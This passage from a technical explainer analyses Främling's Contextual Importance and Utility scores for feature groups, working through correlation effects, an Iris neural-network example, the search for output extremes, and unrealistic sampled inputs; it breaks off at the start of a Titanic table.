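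Grouping can also exaggerate a group's scores, because it combines values that never occur together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1 in the data. The next table compares two functions without interactions, at the instance (0.5, 0.5). The "realistic" columns allow only inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.1.

| Function | Each feature, independent | Pair, independent | Each feature, realistic | Pair, realistic |
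|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the features vary independently, the method gives both functions the same CIs. But the second function hardly changes across realistic inputs, and the pair's CI of 1 comes entirely from impossible combinations. In a real example, König and colleagues found that a wine's residual sugar and density are positively correlated but have opposite effects on its predicted quality. These effects cancel out unless one knows both values.

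Främling's 2020 definition asks for values that are "representative" or realistic, although the software combines the values freely. Following the definition would make the scores depend on correlations between features. In the realistic columns, the sum function has a joint CI of 1 and single CIs of only 0.1, much like OR at (1, 1), even though the sum function contains no interaction. With realistic inputs, a gap between the joint CI and the sum of the single CIs can therefore come from correlated features as well as from an interaction within the group. If the features vary independently, only an interaction can cause such a gap, apart from sampling error.

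### Scores that follow the data

Methods that account for correlation have this difficulty. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define the interaction of two features as their joint effect minus their individual effects. For a linear model, the interaction is zero if the features not under study take fixed reference values, or values drawn independently of the features under study. If their values are instead drawn to fit the features under study, correlation alone creates an interaction.

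For y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give each feature an effect of 1.9 at the instance (1, 1). Of this, 1 comes from the feature's own value and 0.9 from the value it predicts for the other feature. The two effects sum to 3.8, but the output is only 2, so the interaction has to be −1.8. This term corrects the double counting and does not reflect an interaction in the model, which only adds the two features.

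In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to single predictions. They score a feature by the average squared change in the output when the feature's value is replaced with values plausible given the other features. If the model outputs x₁, which has variance 1 and correlation ρ with x₂, the score of x₁ averages 2(1 − ρ²) over all instances. Ignoring the correlation would give 2. At a correlation of 0.9 the score falls to 0.38, and it approaches 0 as the correlation approaches 1, although the model uses only x₁. A score near 0 can thus mean that a feature is irrelevant or that the other features predict it.

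Wang and colleagues therefore also score groups. For the sum x₁ + x₂ with the same correlation of 0.9, their definition gives each feature an average score of 0.38 and the pair an average score of 7.6. They found a similar pattern in a model of hourly bike rentals. During the day, and especially in the evening rush hour, the joint score of temperature, humidity and season was far above the sum of their single scores. The gap was nearly the same for temperature and season alone. Once the season is fixed, only a narrow range of temperatures is plausible, so neither can change much unless the other changes too. The gap does not show how much of it is due to this dependence and how much to interactions in the model.

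The two causes, interaction and correlation between features, can cancel out. König and colleagues give the example of Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, where the features have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. The same is true of Y = X₁ + X₂ with independent features, so joint and single scores cannot distinguish the two cases. König and colleagues tell them apart by fitting another model that allows no interactions between the features and measuring how much it leaves unexplained.

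Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reflect correlation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it should not, because setting a feature to a value differs from observing that value. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that ignoring correlation tests the model on inputs that never occur and can produce implausibly large scores.

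Chen and colleagues hold that whether a ranking should reflect correlation depends on its purpose, and their experiments support this. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their top-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking ignored correlation, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's output. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A ranking that reflected correlation found more of the 40, which is more useful to a biologist who wants to know about the genes and has little interest in one particular model.

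CI serves the applicant's purpose. Främling and colleagues stated in 2021 that they were concerned with influence that acts solely through the model, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim about dependencies. A feature the model does not use always has a CI of 0, however strongly it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues illustrate the alternative, an explanation that reflects correlation, with a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Body mass index still receives credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. They note that such explanations could help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute. CI can measure how much a model relies on a group of such stand-ins, but only if somebody already suspects them and groups them.

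## The Iris example: sepal and petal size and shape

In his 2020 paper *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, Främling trained a neural network on the Iris data and explained its output for one flower. He grouped the two petal features into the concept "petal size and shape" and the two sepal features into "sepal size and shape". He reported the importance and utility of each feature, of both concepts and of all four features together. Readers can use these scores to work out how each concept could affect each of the network's three outputs.

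The network was of the INKA type, which Främling and Graillot presented in 1995. Its outputs depend on how close a flower's measurements are to reference points learned in training. When the measurements are far from every reference point, the outputs move towards their average values rather than to extremes. This is useful because calculating CI and CU involves flowers with very odd proportions.

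The flower has sepals 7 cm long and 3.2 cm wide, and petals 6 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. Främling made it up as a fairly typical virginica, so it is not one of the 150 flowers in the data set. The network gives it 0.012 for setosa, 0.158 for versicolor and 0.830 for virginica. Anjomshoae and colleagues used the same four measurements in 2019 but swapped the sepal and petal labels, so their scores describe a different flower.

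For each group, the software tried 1,000 random variants of the flower within predefined ranges. The natural choice is the range of each measurement in the data. According to *ML Sensitivity Indices*, a tutorial for the Python library QMCPy, Iris sepals are 4.3 to 7.9 cm long and 2.0 to 4.4 cm wide, and petals are 1.0 to 6.9 cm long and 0.1 to 2.5 cm wide.

Främling published these scores:

| Group | CI, setosa | CI, versicolor | CI, virginica | CU, setosa | CU, versicolor | CU, virginica |
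|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.067 | 0.242 | 0.309 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.990 |
| Sepal width | 0.044 | 0.234 | 0.278 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.880 |
| Petal length | 0.314 | 0.640 | 0.638 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.995 |
| Petal width | 0.061 | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.087 | 0.302 | 0.729 |
| **Sepal size and shape** | 0.087 | 0.320 | 0.399 | 0.030 | 0.104 | 0.910 |
| **Petal size and shape** | 0.408 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.023 | 0.189 | 0.809 |
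| **All four features** | 0.869 | 0.927 | 0.920 | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.886 |

### Why virginica?

The petals have a CI of 0.903, which means that changing them alone could move the virginica score across about nine tenths of its possible range. Their CU of 0.809 means that their current size and shape suit virginica well. The sepals have a CI of 0.399 and a CU of 0.910. Without numbers, the explanation could be, "This is a virginica mainly because of the size and shape of its petals. The sepals also fit, but they matter less."

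The sepals' higher utility means that hardly any other sepals would give a higher virginica score, not that the sepals contribute more to the score. Changing the petals could lower the score by at most 0.73 (CI × CU), and changing the sepals could lower it by at most 0.36. In Främling's bar charts, the length of a bar represents CI, and its colour runs from red to dark green as CU increases. The sepal bar is less than half as long as the petal bar but a darker green, so a reader who goes by colour would wrongly conclude that the sepals contribute more.

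Verbal labels can also hide the difference. On the scale that Anjomshoae and colleagues used, the petals are "highly important" and the sepals "important", but both are "very typical" because both utilities are above 0.75.

The emphasis on petals fits the data. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), a paper on automated data analysis, reports that the species' mean petal lengths differ by up to 4.1 cm and their mean petal widths by up to 1.8 cm. Sepal measurements differ less on average and overlap considerably more between species.

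The petals also explain why the network did not classify the flower as versicolor. They are about as important for versicolor (CI = 0.895) as for virginica, but their utility for versicolor is low (CU = 0.189). The petals' utilities for the two species add up to almost 1, as do those of petal length alone (0.995 for virginica and 0.008 for versicolor). This is because the network's three scores for this flower add up to 1, and most of what virginica loses when the petals change goes to versicolor.

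### What changing each part could do

CI and CU describe one output at a time, but the predicted species depends on which of the three outputs is highest. To see whether a group could change the prediction, we need its output ranges for all three species. Främling's paper does not list these ranges, so we calculated those in the next table from his scores and the formulas given earlier. Rounding makes them uncertain by about 0.001.

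| Group changed | Setosa (now 0.012) | Versicolor (now 0.158) | Virginica (now 0.830) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.012 to 0.079 | 0.154 to 0.396 | 0.524 to 0.833 |
| Sepal width | 0.006 to 0.050 | 0.128 to 0.362 | 0.585 to 0.863 |
| Petal length | 0.007 to 0.321 | 0.153 to 0.793 | 0.195 to 0.833 |
| Petal width | 0.007 to 0.068 | 0.041 to 0.429 | 0.503 to 0.951 |
| **Sepal size and shape** | 0.009 to 0.096 | 0.125 to 0.445 | 0.467 to 0.866 |
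| **Petal size and shape** | 0.003 to 0.411 | −0.011 to 0.884 | 0.099 to 1.002 |
| **All four features** | 0.001 to 0.870 | 0.056 to 0.983 | 0.015 to 0.935 |

Two of the petal ranges extend slightly beyond 0 or 1, so the network's outputs are not strictly probabilities. Some ranges in the last row are too narrow because the search over all four features missed extremes that the search over the petal features found.

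In a random search, changing only the sepals never changed the network's classification from virginica. The virginica score stayed above about 0.467, while versicolor stayed below 0.445 and setosa below 0.10. The CI of 0.399 shows only that different sepals could make the network much less confident, and a reader could easily assume that they could also change the species. But the margin is only 0.022, and a random search can miss the true extremes, so a more thorough search might find sepals that do change the classification.

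Petal length is the only feature that could change the prediction by itself. It can raise the versicolor score to about 0.79, which leaves at most 0.21 for virginica if the three scores still add up to 1. The ranges support that assumption. For example, the lowest virginica score for sepal length and the highest scores of the other two species add up to 0.999. Petal width nearly changes the prediction, but virginica stays above 0.50 and versicolor below 0.43.

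Changing petal length alone cannot make the classifier label the flower a setosa. Setosa's score would reach at most 0.321, leaving 0.679 for the other two species, so at least one of them would score about 0.34 or more. Changing both petal features can raise setosa's score to 0.411. The ranges are not enough to tell whether setosa would then have the highest score, because that depends on how the other two species divide the remaining 0.589.

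### Opening the petal concept

Someone who accepts that the petals are the main reason may ask which petal measurement is responsible. Främling answers with a chart of the two petal features relative to the concept. Dividing the values in his table gives a relative importance of about 0.71 for petal length (0.638/0.903) and about 0.50 for petal width (0.448/0.903).

These numbers add up to 1.21, so they are not shares of a whole. The sum exceeds 1 because the effects of length and width overlap. Changing the length alone can lower the virginica score from 0.830 to 0.195, and changing the width alone can lower it to 0.503. Changing both can lower it to 0.099, whereas adding the two separate falls would give −0.13. Once the length has lowered the score as far as it can, the width can lower it by less than another 0.1. The overlap is larger for the sepals, whose two features have relative importances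 of 0.77 and 0.70.

Främling notes that the petals could be even more typical of virginica, and most of the room for improvement is in their width. Petal length has a CU of 0.995, which is almost ideal, and a different length could raise the virginica score by only 0.003. Petal width has a CU of 0.729, and a different width could raise the score by 0.12, to 0.951. Since virginica has the largest petals of the three species, the improvement probably requires wider ones.

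For versicolor, the relative importances are similar, at 0.72 for length and 0.43 for width. Both features are unfavourable, with a CU of 0.008 for length and 0.302 for width. The petals are therefore untypical of versicolor mainly because of their length, which is close to the worst possible for that species.

### Why setosa needs both parts to change

The setosa score, by contrast, can become high only if both the sepals and the petals change. Changing the sepals alone can raise it to 0.096 at most and changing the petals alone to 0.411, but changing both can raise it to 0.870. The CI is 0.087 for the sepals and 0.408 for the petals, a sum of 0.495, but 0.869 for all four features together.

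Real setosa flowers suggest a reason. The first five in the data set have sepals 4.6 to 5.1 cm long, and petals 1.3 to 1.5 cm long and 0.2 cm wide. If we gave Främling's flower petals of that size, it would still have 7 cm sepals, which would be very unusual because long sepals go with long petals. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* (2021) lists a correlation of 0.87 between the two lengths. The altered flower would be far from all the examples, setosa or not, and an INKA network's outputs drift towards the average when that happens. A flower with small sepals and 6 cm petals would be no closer to a setosa, because the setosas in the training data are small in both respects.

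Främling writes that none of the features is typical of setosa and that modifying any of the values will not change the situation. This is correct when only one feature changes at a time. But someone who saw only the two concepts could conclude that the network would never classify such a flower as setosa, whatever its measurements, since neither concept alone can raise the score above 0.411. The flower is like the loan applicant who lacks both a sufficient income and a clean credit record, except that each change to the flower has some effect on its own.

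The virginica scores show the opposite pattern. The CIs of 0.399 for the sepals and 0.903 for the petals add up to 1.302, but the joint CI is only 0.920. The search made the joint CI slightly too low, but even a CI of 1 would be well below the sum. Changing the sepals could lower the flower's virginica score by 0.363, and changing the petals could lower it by 0.731. These drops add up to 1.094, but the score can fall by only 0.830.

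Versicolor resembles virginica in this respect, with a sum of 1.215 and a joint CI of 0.927. For versicolor, the overlap is in how far the score can rise. Changing only the petals can raise it to 0.884, and changing the sepals as well raises it only to 0.983.

The two concepts combine differently for each species. Changing either the sepals or the petals makes the flower less like a virginica. Changing the petals alone can make it a clear versicolor, but it becomes a clear setosa only when both change. Explaining why the flower is not a setosa therefore requires the joint score of all four features, while the petals are nearly enough to explain why it is not a versicolor.

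### When one feature has more influence than its group

For this flower, petal length oddly has a larger contextual influence on the virginica score than "petal size and shape", which contains it. With the usual reference level of 0.5, the influence of petal length is 0.638 × (0.995 − 0.5) = 0.316, and that of "petal size and shape" is 0.903 × (0.809 − 0.5) = 0.279.

This is correct because, with a reference level of 0.5, influence is half the difference between how far the output could fall and how far it could rise. The following figures are for virginica, and all except CI are calculated from Främling's scores.

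| Group | CI | Possible fall | Possible rise | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.635 | 0.003 | 0.316 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.327 | 0.121 | 0.103 |
| **Petal size and shape** | 0.903 | 0.731 | 0.172 | 0.279 |
| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.306 | 0.003 | 0.151 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.245 | 0.033 | 0.106 |
| **Sepal size and shape** | 0.399 | 0.363 | 0.036 | 0.164 |

Adding petal width to petal length increases the possible fall in the output by 0.096 and the possible rise by 0.169. This moves the midpoint of the range from 0.514 to 0.551, closer to the current output of 0.830. Unlike CI, influence can therefore be smaller for a group than for one of its members.

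A reader who sees only the influences could wrongly conclude that petal length matters more than the petals as a whole, or that petal width counts against virginica, since including it lowers the influence from 0.316 to 0.279. Petal width has a positive influence of its own, 0.103. It ranks last among the four features by influence, just behind sepal width, but second by importance, because its current value leaves room for improvement and influence subtracts that room from the possible loss.

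Whether the reversal occurs depends on the reference level. Each species makes up a third of the Iris data, so 1/3 is a reasonable alternative to 0.5. At that level, petal length has an influence of 0.422 and the petals have 0.430, which restores the expected order. Petal length has the larger influence only if the reference level is above about 0.36.

With a reference level of 0, influence equals the possible fall, so a group's influence can never be smaller than that of one of its members. Patil and Främling suggest 0 for intrusion detection, where each feature can only add to the evidence of a threat. In his 2023 paper on importance and influence, Främling argues for 0.5 as a default because it has a constant meaning, such as "averagely typical", whatever the model or data. For this flower, however, using 0.5 makes the comparison between a concept and its member misleading.

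The contrast between virginica and versicolor has the same problem. With the versicolor utilities as reference levels, the petals get 0.903 × (0.809 − 0.189) = 0.56, while petal length alone gets 0.638 × (0.995 − 0.008) = 0.63. The sepals get 0.32.

For an instance very close to average, all influences can be zero, which Främling (2024) calls a "null explanation". He recommends plotting the possible fall and rise instead, which would also prevent the confusion over petal length.

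### The same flower in other models

All these scores describe one trained network, so it is worth checking which of them depend on it. Främling (2020), in *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI*, explained the same flower with another INKA network, which gave it 0.022 for setosa, 0.117 for versicolor and 0.861 for virginica. Some of the scores barely changed:

| Score | First network | Second network |
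|---|---|---|
| Setosa: CI of sepals + CI of petals | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| Setosa: CI of all four features | 0.869 | 0.824 |
| Virginica: CI of petals | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Virginica: CU of petals | 0.809 | 0.829 |
| Virginica: CI of sepals | 0.399 | 0.370 |
| Virginica: CU of sepals | 0.910 | 0.613 |

Setosa again needs both parts to change, and the petals again dominate the explanation of virginica. Oddly, petal length again has a higher influence (0.355) than the petals (0.303). The second network also strengthens the conclusion that changing only the sepals cannot change the species, since the values calculated from its scores stay above 0.63 for virginica and below 0.30 for versicolor.

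The sepals' utility for virginica is much less stable between the two networks. Their CU is 0.910 in the first, which suggests that they are nearly ideal for a virginica, and 0.613 in the second, which suggests that they are only somewhat better than the middle of the range. Other sepals could raise the virginica score by about 0.04 in the first network and 0.14 in the second. Describing the sepals as very typical of virginica would therefore reflect a detail of the first network more than a fact about irises.

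Results differ more between types of model. Främling's guide to his R package, *R implementation of Contextual Importance and Utility for Explainable AI*, explains the flower's classification by linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, and by a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Both give virginica a score close to 1. Sepal length has a CI of 0.309 in the first INKA network, but only 0.023 in the discriminant analysis and 0.034 in the random forest. Changing the sepal length never takes the virginica score below 0.96 in these two models, but can lower it to 0.524 in the INKA network. The INKA networks tend to give average outputs for unusual flowers, such as one with short sepals and 6 cm petals, which may explain part of the sepals' importance in those networks.

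A decision tree also gives a different result for setosa. The QMCPy tutorial trained one on 100 flowers, and the tree classified 94% of the other 50 correctly. The tutorial then varied all four measurements independently over their ranges and calculated how much of the variance in each species' score each group of measurements explains. Petal length alone explains nearly all the variance for setosa. The tree classifies any flower with short petals as a setosa, even one with 7 cm sepals. The need to change both the sepals and the petals therefore comes from the INKA networks, not from setosas or classifiers in general.

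For virginica, the petals explain 77% of the variance in the tree's score, the sepals 5%, and combinations of the two the remaining 18%. The tutorial concludes that the sepals do not contribute significantly. This slightly understates their role, because sepal length is involved in 23% of the variance when combinations are included. These shares describe the tree's behaviour over all possible measurements, not for a single flower, so they cannot be compared directly with CI. But like Främling's scores, they show that the petals matter far more than the sepals.

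The models disagree about which petal measurement matters more. In the tree, petal width explains 33% of the variance for virginica and petal length 28%, while in both INKA networks length is clearly more important than width. *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning* reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two measurements in the Iris data, so this disagreement is unsurprising. "Mainly because of its petals" is therefore a safer explanation across these models than "mainly because of its petal length", although only the second describes what the INKA networks specifically do.

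## Finding the extremes: sampling, cost and unrealistic inputs

To estimate a group's output range, the software runs the model on a sample of altered instances and keeps the lowest and highest outputs. In 2020, Främling called this the method's most critical step for producing explanations that match the model.

Sampled outputs always lie within the true output range but may miss its extremes, so the estimated range is either correct or too narrow. With a fixed reference range, CI is therefore either correct or too low. CU is too high if the sample misses the highest output, and too low if it misses the lowest.

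### How the software chooses its samples

The 2020 version copies the instance N times and, in each copy, gives the group's features new random values within their allowed ranges. N is the only setting, and Främling used 1,000 for the Iris scores.

The R package adds some fixed samples. In its source code, Främling (2019) set the default number of samples to 100. For the petals of the flower in the Iris example, they are:

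- the flower itself
- four flowers in which one petal measurement has its lowest or highest allowed value and the other is unchanged
- 95 flowers with random petal lengths and widths.

For categorical variables, such as cabin class on the Titanic, the package generates every combination of values and increases the number of samples if necessary. It then pairs these combinations with the numerical values row by row, in random order. For "wealth" (class and fare), only one row contains the lowest fare, so the package tests that fare with just one of the seven classes.

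None of the fixed samples has extreme values for two numerical features at once. According to a comment in the code, the procedure should cover such combinations.

According to Främling's 2024 paper, the Python package starts with every combination of lowest and highest values, which we can call the corners. Petal length ranges from 1.0 to 6.9 cm and petal width from 0.1 to 2.5 cm, so the petals have four corners. The package combines the corners with every combination of categories, adds random samples until it reaches the requested number (100 by default), and then adds the instance itself.

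### When the search is exact

If every feature in a group is categorical, trying every combination gives the exact extremes. For a single numerical feature, both packages also find them exactly if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, because they always try both ends of its range. Främling stated this condition in 2023.

The Python package has the same guarantee for groups. Starting from the input with the highest output, we can move each feature in turn to whichever end of its range does not lower the output, which leads to a corner with an output at least as high. This works even if increasing a feature raises the output for some values of the other features and lowers it for others.

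The R package has no such guarantee. For y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 at the instance (0.5, 0.5), its fixed samples only reach outputs of 0.25 and 0.75. It needs random samples close to (0, 0) and (1, 1) to find the rest of the range. With 95 random samples, the expected CI is 0.87 instead of 1.

Checking the corners doesn't find an extreme that lies inside the range. The sombrero function, sin(r)/r, has outputs from −0.217 to 1, but its output is 0.071 at all four corners. The peak is narrow, so 96 random points have only a 37% chance of including one with an output above 0.9. With 996 points, the chance is over 99%. Versicolor is a practical example of an interior extreme, since its probability is highest for medium-sized petals.

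Knowing how the model works can make the search unnecessary. A linear model needs only two samples per feature, and the extremes of an INKA network lie at or near the reference points it learned in training. A single decision tree has a limited number of possible outputs, so a program could check every output compatible with the fixed features. The documentation of the Python package py-ciu explains how users can replace the default search with their own.

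### How cost and error grow with the group

A group of k numerical features has 2ᵏ corners. This table shows how the R package would handle a simple average of k features, each between 0 and 1, if the group contains all of them and the instance is in the middle. The correct CI is always 1, and the last two columns give approximate expected values.

| Features in the group | Corners | CI with 100 samples | CI with 1,000 samples |
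|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Large groups of features look much less important than they are, because random values for ten features are very unlikely to be all high or all low. Each of the ten features on its own gets the correct CI of 0.1. These CIs add up to more than twice the group's estimated CI, which a reader could mistake for a sign of overlapping effects.

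The Python package computes all of these averages correctly, but the number of model runs doubles with each numerical feature. Ten features require 1,024 runs and twenty require over a million. Främling's description of the procedure mentions no upper limit. Categorical features multiply the number further. The Titanic model has four numerical features, seven classes, four ports and two sexes, so the group of all seven features requires 16 × 56 = 896 runs.

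The package also draws fewer random samples as the number of corners grows. Seven numerical features have 128 corners, more than the default of 100 samples, so the package tries no interior points except the instance itself. It would then miss a peak like versicolor's unless the user requested more samples.

Främling's published tests of speed and stability cover only single features. In 2023, he compared CI with sampled Shapley values, using the same sample sizes. For a function with four features, CI took 618 seconds and Shapley values took 35,501. The difference was much smaller for the Titanic model, where CI took 6,463 seconds and Shapley values took 15,009. Over 50 repetitions, contextual influence hardly varied, while the Shapley values and LIME's results varied considerably. He concluded that his method's explanations remain identical from run to run.

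That claim is too strong even for single features. In the examples in *R implementation of Contextual Importance and Utility for Explainable AI*, three calculations with the same model give Johnny D's fare a CI of 0.170, 0.162 and 0.148, whereas his age has a CI of 0.708 every time. A search that finds the same extremes each time can still be wrong every time, as it would be for the sombrero function if it tried only the corners of the input range and no random samples.

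The same guide uses 1,000 samples for concepts and 100 for their members, which makes sense because a concept has more combinations to search. Främling's R manual likewise suggests calculating a concept's range separately with a larger sample. Reusing that range for every member also keeps the reference range the same across calculations.

### The missing extremes in the Iris table

In the Iris scores from 2020, the search over all four features missed extremes that the search over the petals found. The calculated ranges therefore break the subset rule for two species:

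| Extreme | Petal width alone | Both petal features | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest virginica output | 0.951 | 1.002 | 0.935 |
| Lowest versicolor output | 0.041 | −0.011 | 0.056 |

The 0.067 gaps between the last two columns are too large to be rounding errors. Even the search over petal width alone found more extreme outputs than the search over all four features.

The likely cause is too few samples. A thousand random points cover two features about as densely as a grid with 32 values per feature, but for four features the equivalent grid has only five or six. To match the best result for the petals, the four-feature search also had to find suitable sepal measurements by chance. The two-feature search kept the flower's own sepal measurements, which already suited virginica. The two gaps are equal, which suggests that both come from missing the same region, where virginica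 gains as much as versicolor loses.

We can partly correct the scores without running the network again, because any output found for a subset also belongs to the group's range. Including the petal results raises the joint CI from 0.920 to at least 0.988 for virginica and from 0.927 to at least 0.994 for versicolor. If the other end of each range is correct, the joint CU falls from 0.886 to 0.825 for virginica and rises from 0.110 to 0.170 for versicolor. Software could make this correction automatically whenever it scores a group and its members.

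### The claim of guaranteed faithfulness

In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Främling writes that CI and CU guarantee that explanations are faithful to the model. He argues that the method works directly on the model, while LIME explains a simpler stand-in that may behave differently.

Stand-ins can be misleading. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted simple logistic models to a neural network's outputs in the neighbourhoods of 50 points near its decision boundary. At the points themselves, the stand-ins' probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. The errors were smaller further away, so an average over the whole neighbourhood hid how poor the fit was at the point of interest.

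CI and CU avoid this error because every output in the sample comes from the model. If the software reports that changing the petals can lower the virginica score to 0.099, some petal values in its sample produced that score. But other values might lower it further, and Främling's paper says that finding the exact extremes requires trying every possible value. The guarantee therefore applies to CI and CU as defined, but to estimates of them only when the search is exact. In the Iris table, the estimates for all four features are wrong, even though the network produced every output used to calculate them.

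### Petals that no iris has

A more thorough search can make unrealistic inputs a bigger problem. Petal length and width are strongly correlated, but the Python package always tests a petal 6.9 cm long and 0.1 cm wide, and another 1 cm long and 2.5 cm wide. The training data contained no such flowers, so the network's outputs for them may mean little.

Unrealistic inputs are common when features are strongly correlated. Burger simulated two features with a correlation of 0.95 and added independent noise to each, with the same spread as the features. About 67% of the resulting points were in regions as sparse as those of the rarest 10% of normal points. When the noise followed the correlation, the share was 18%. Burger's points were scattered around an instance, while Främling's software covers the whole allowed range, so its share of unrealistic inputs is unlikely to be lower.

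Unrealistic inputs can also distort CI more than they distort methods that average over many samples. Of the sampled outputs, CI and CU use only the lowest and highest, so a single sample with unrealistic petal measurements can determine both scores.

Unrealistic inputs also affect tests of explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a model may react to altered inputs because it breaks down on unfamiliar data, rather than because the altered features are important. Främling has proposed three ways to deal with unrealistic inputs.

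### Using models that stay within bounds

Främling argued in 2020 that unrealistic inputs are not a problem for a classifier whose outputs always stay between 0 and 1. His 2024 paper lists linear discriminant analysis, random forests and gradient boosting among the models that usually behave predictably outside the training data, and says that INKA networks guarantee outputs within bounds. However, the Iris network produced outputs slightly outside the 0 to 1 range for some petals (−0.011 and 1.002).

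The larger difficulty is that an output within bounds can still be meaningless. In linear discriminant analysis, the probabilities approach 0 and 1 far from the boundaries between classes, so the model can give a probability near 0 or 1 for a petal that could not exist. These extreme probabilities count fully towards the petals' CI. Preventing this would require a guarantee that unrealistic inputs never give outputs outside the range that realistic inputs give, and keeping outputs between 0 and 1 does not provide it.

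*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes ReCalX, a method that adjusts a model's probabilities for the kinds of altered inputs an explanation uses, so that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. This is easier when the altered input still has a correct label, like a photograph of a dog with some parts hidden, than when it is an invented petal with no true species to check the probability against. The resulting explanation describes the adjusted model, which matters if the original model makes the decisions.

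### Keeping samples close to the data

Främling's second proposal is to remove or correct samples that are impossible or too far from the training data. Some corrections are easy, such as ensuring that a passenger has exactly one cabin class. His 2024 paper leaves the general case for future research.

Burger's experiments show that samples can be unrealistic even when the noise preserves correlations between features. In a breast cancer data set, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise made 66.4% of the samples unusual, and noise that followed the correlation reduced this to 11.7%. But with five features of the Adult income data, about 73% of the samples were physically impossible with either kind of noise, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Most people in the data have zero for both, so random noise easily makes one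 of them negative. Främling's samplers avoid this particular error by staying within each feature's allowed range.

Burger also drew whole records from the 150 people most similar to the instance, which produced no impossible values. In another experiment on the same data, a detector flagged 4.2% of such samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real people not used to build the sample, so the samples were more typical than the population. They may be fine for describing how a model treats similar people, but a search for extremes among them would miss many realistic ones.

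For groups, one could give the flower the petals of each of the 150 real irises in turn. This takes 150 runs of the model for a group of any size and involves no random sampling. But some of the resulting flowers are still unrealistic, such as one with setosa petals and 7 cm sepals. The subset rule also no longer holds if one replaces the values of single features in the same way. Changing only the length can produce a petal that no real iris has, so petal length could score higher than the petals as a whole.

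Discarding samples too far from the data would preserve the subset rule, since any acceptable change to petal length is also an acceptable change to the petals as a whole. But the result would depend on the distance limit. A strict limit would allow little change to the petals while the sepals stay at 7 cm, so the petals' CI would fall even though the network had not changed.

Generative models can produce more realistic samples. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a model called LaMa to fill hidden regions with plausible content. Its altered images resembled the original data more than LIME's did, and its explanations scored better on a quality measure, but it takes more computing than LIME. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a generative model itself has to be checked. A further difficulty for CI is that a model that mostly generates typical content will rarely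 generate the content that gives the lowest or highest output.

More realistic samples can also change an explanation without any visible gain in accuracy. Burger used LIME's procedure to explain 250 predictions about income, first with real combinations of values and then with each feature's values shuffled among the samples. The most important feature changed in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger drew new samples of real combinations. The linear models from both kinds of samples matched the original model about equally well on nearby real people. The test did not include CI, but it suggests that accuracy alone may not be enough to choose a sampler.

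### Treating strange scores as a warning

Finally, Främling proposes deliberately using unrealistic inputs to find faults in a model. A CI or CU outside the range 0 to 1 shows that the model has produced an output it should not. This can help someone who wants to know, for example, how a classifier would react to a faulty sensor or a typing error.

However, the warning misses many faults. Random forests and most neural network classifiers cannot produce probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, even for unrealistic inputs. If the instance is in the sample, CU also stays within its range, because the current output always lies between the lowest and highest. CI exceeds 1 only if the group's output range is wider than the reference range, so a classifier whose outputs ran from −0.3 to 0.6 would have a CI of 0.9 and would not trigger the warning. In the Iris table, the petals' CI is 0.903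 for virginica and 0.895 for versicolor, even though both output ranges extend beyond the bounds.

It is safer to compare the lowest and highest outputs directly with the permitted range and look at the inputs that produced them. Främling's R code returns the two outputs but discards the inputs, so a user cannot tell whether a high CI for the petals comes from a normal setosa petal or from one 6.9 cm long and 0.1 cm wide. Saving those two inputs would require no extra model runs.

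## Choosing, naming and nesting the groups

Someone has to decide which features to vary together before the search for extremes can start. In the software, a vocabulary is a list of concept names, each with the column numbers of its features. The guide to Främling's R package, *ciu*, defines one for the Titanic model with the concepts "wealth" and "family" from the earlier example, and leaves sex, age and port of embarkation as single features. To build a higher level, the analyst defines another concept that lists all the features of the concepts below it.

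Främling mentions that groups could be based on dependencies between features, but he considers it more useful to start from the needs of the person receiving the explanation. The vocabulary could change during a conversation. Anjomshoae and colleagues compare this to how people try other words when a listener does not understand.

This freedom leaves a lot to judgement. In *R/TextualCIU.R*, the source file that generates the R package's textual explanations, an example for the Boston Housing data groups the crime rate, the pupil-teacher ratio and the share of "lower status" residents into a concept called "SOCIAL". Another analyst might group the pupil-teacher ratio with the property tax rate under "public services". Both vocabularies are reasonable, but they would lead to different explanations of the same price.

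### From output to concept to feature

An explanation starts with the model's output, lists the concepts that could change it, and then breaks down any concept the reader asks about. The guide does this for Johnny D, a boy on the Titanic, whose predicted probability of survival is 0.666. The scores within the "family" concept are relative to that concept's own output range.

| Level | Item | CI | CU | Words in the explanation |
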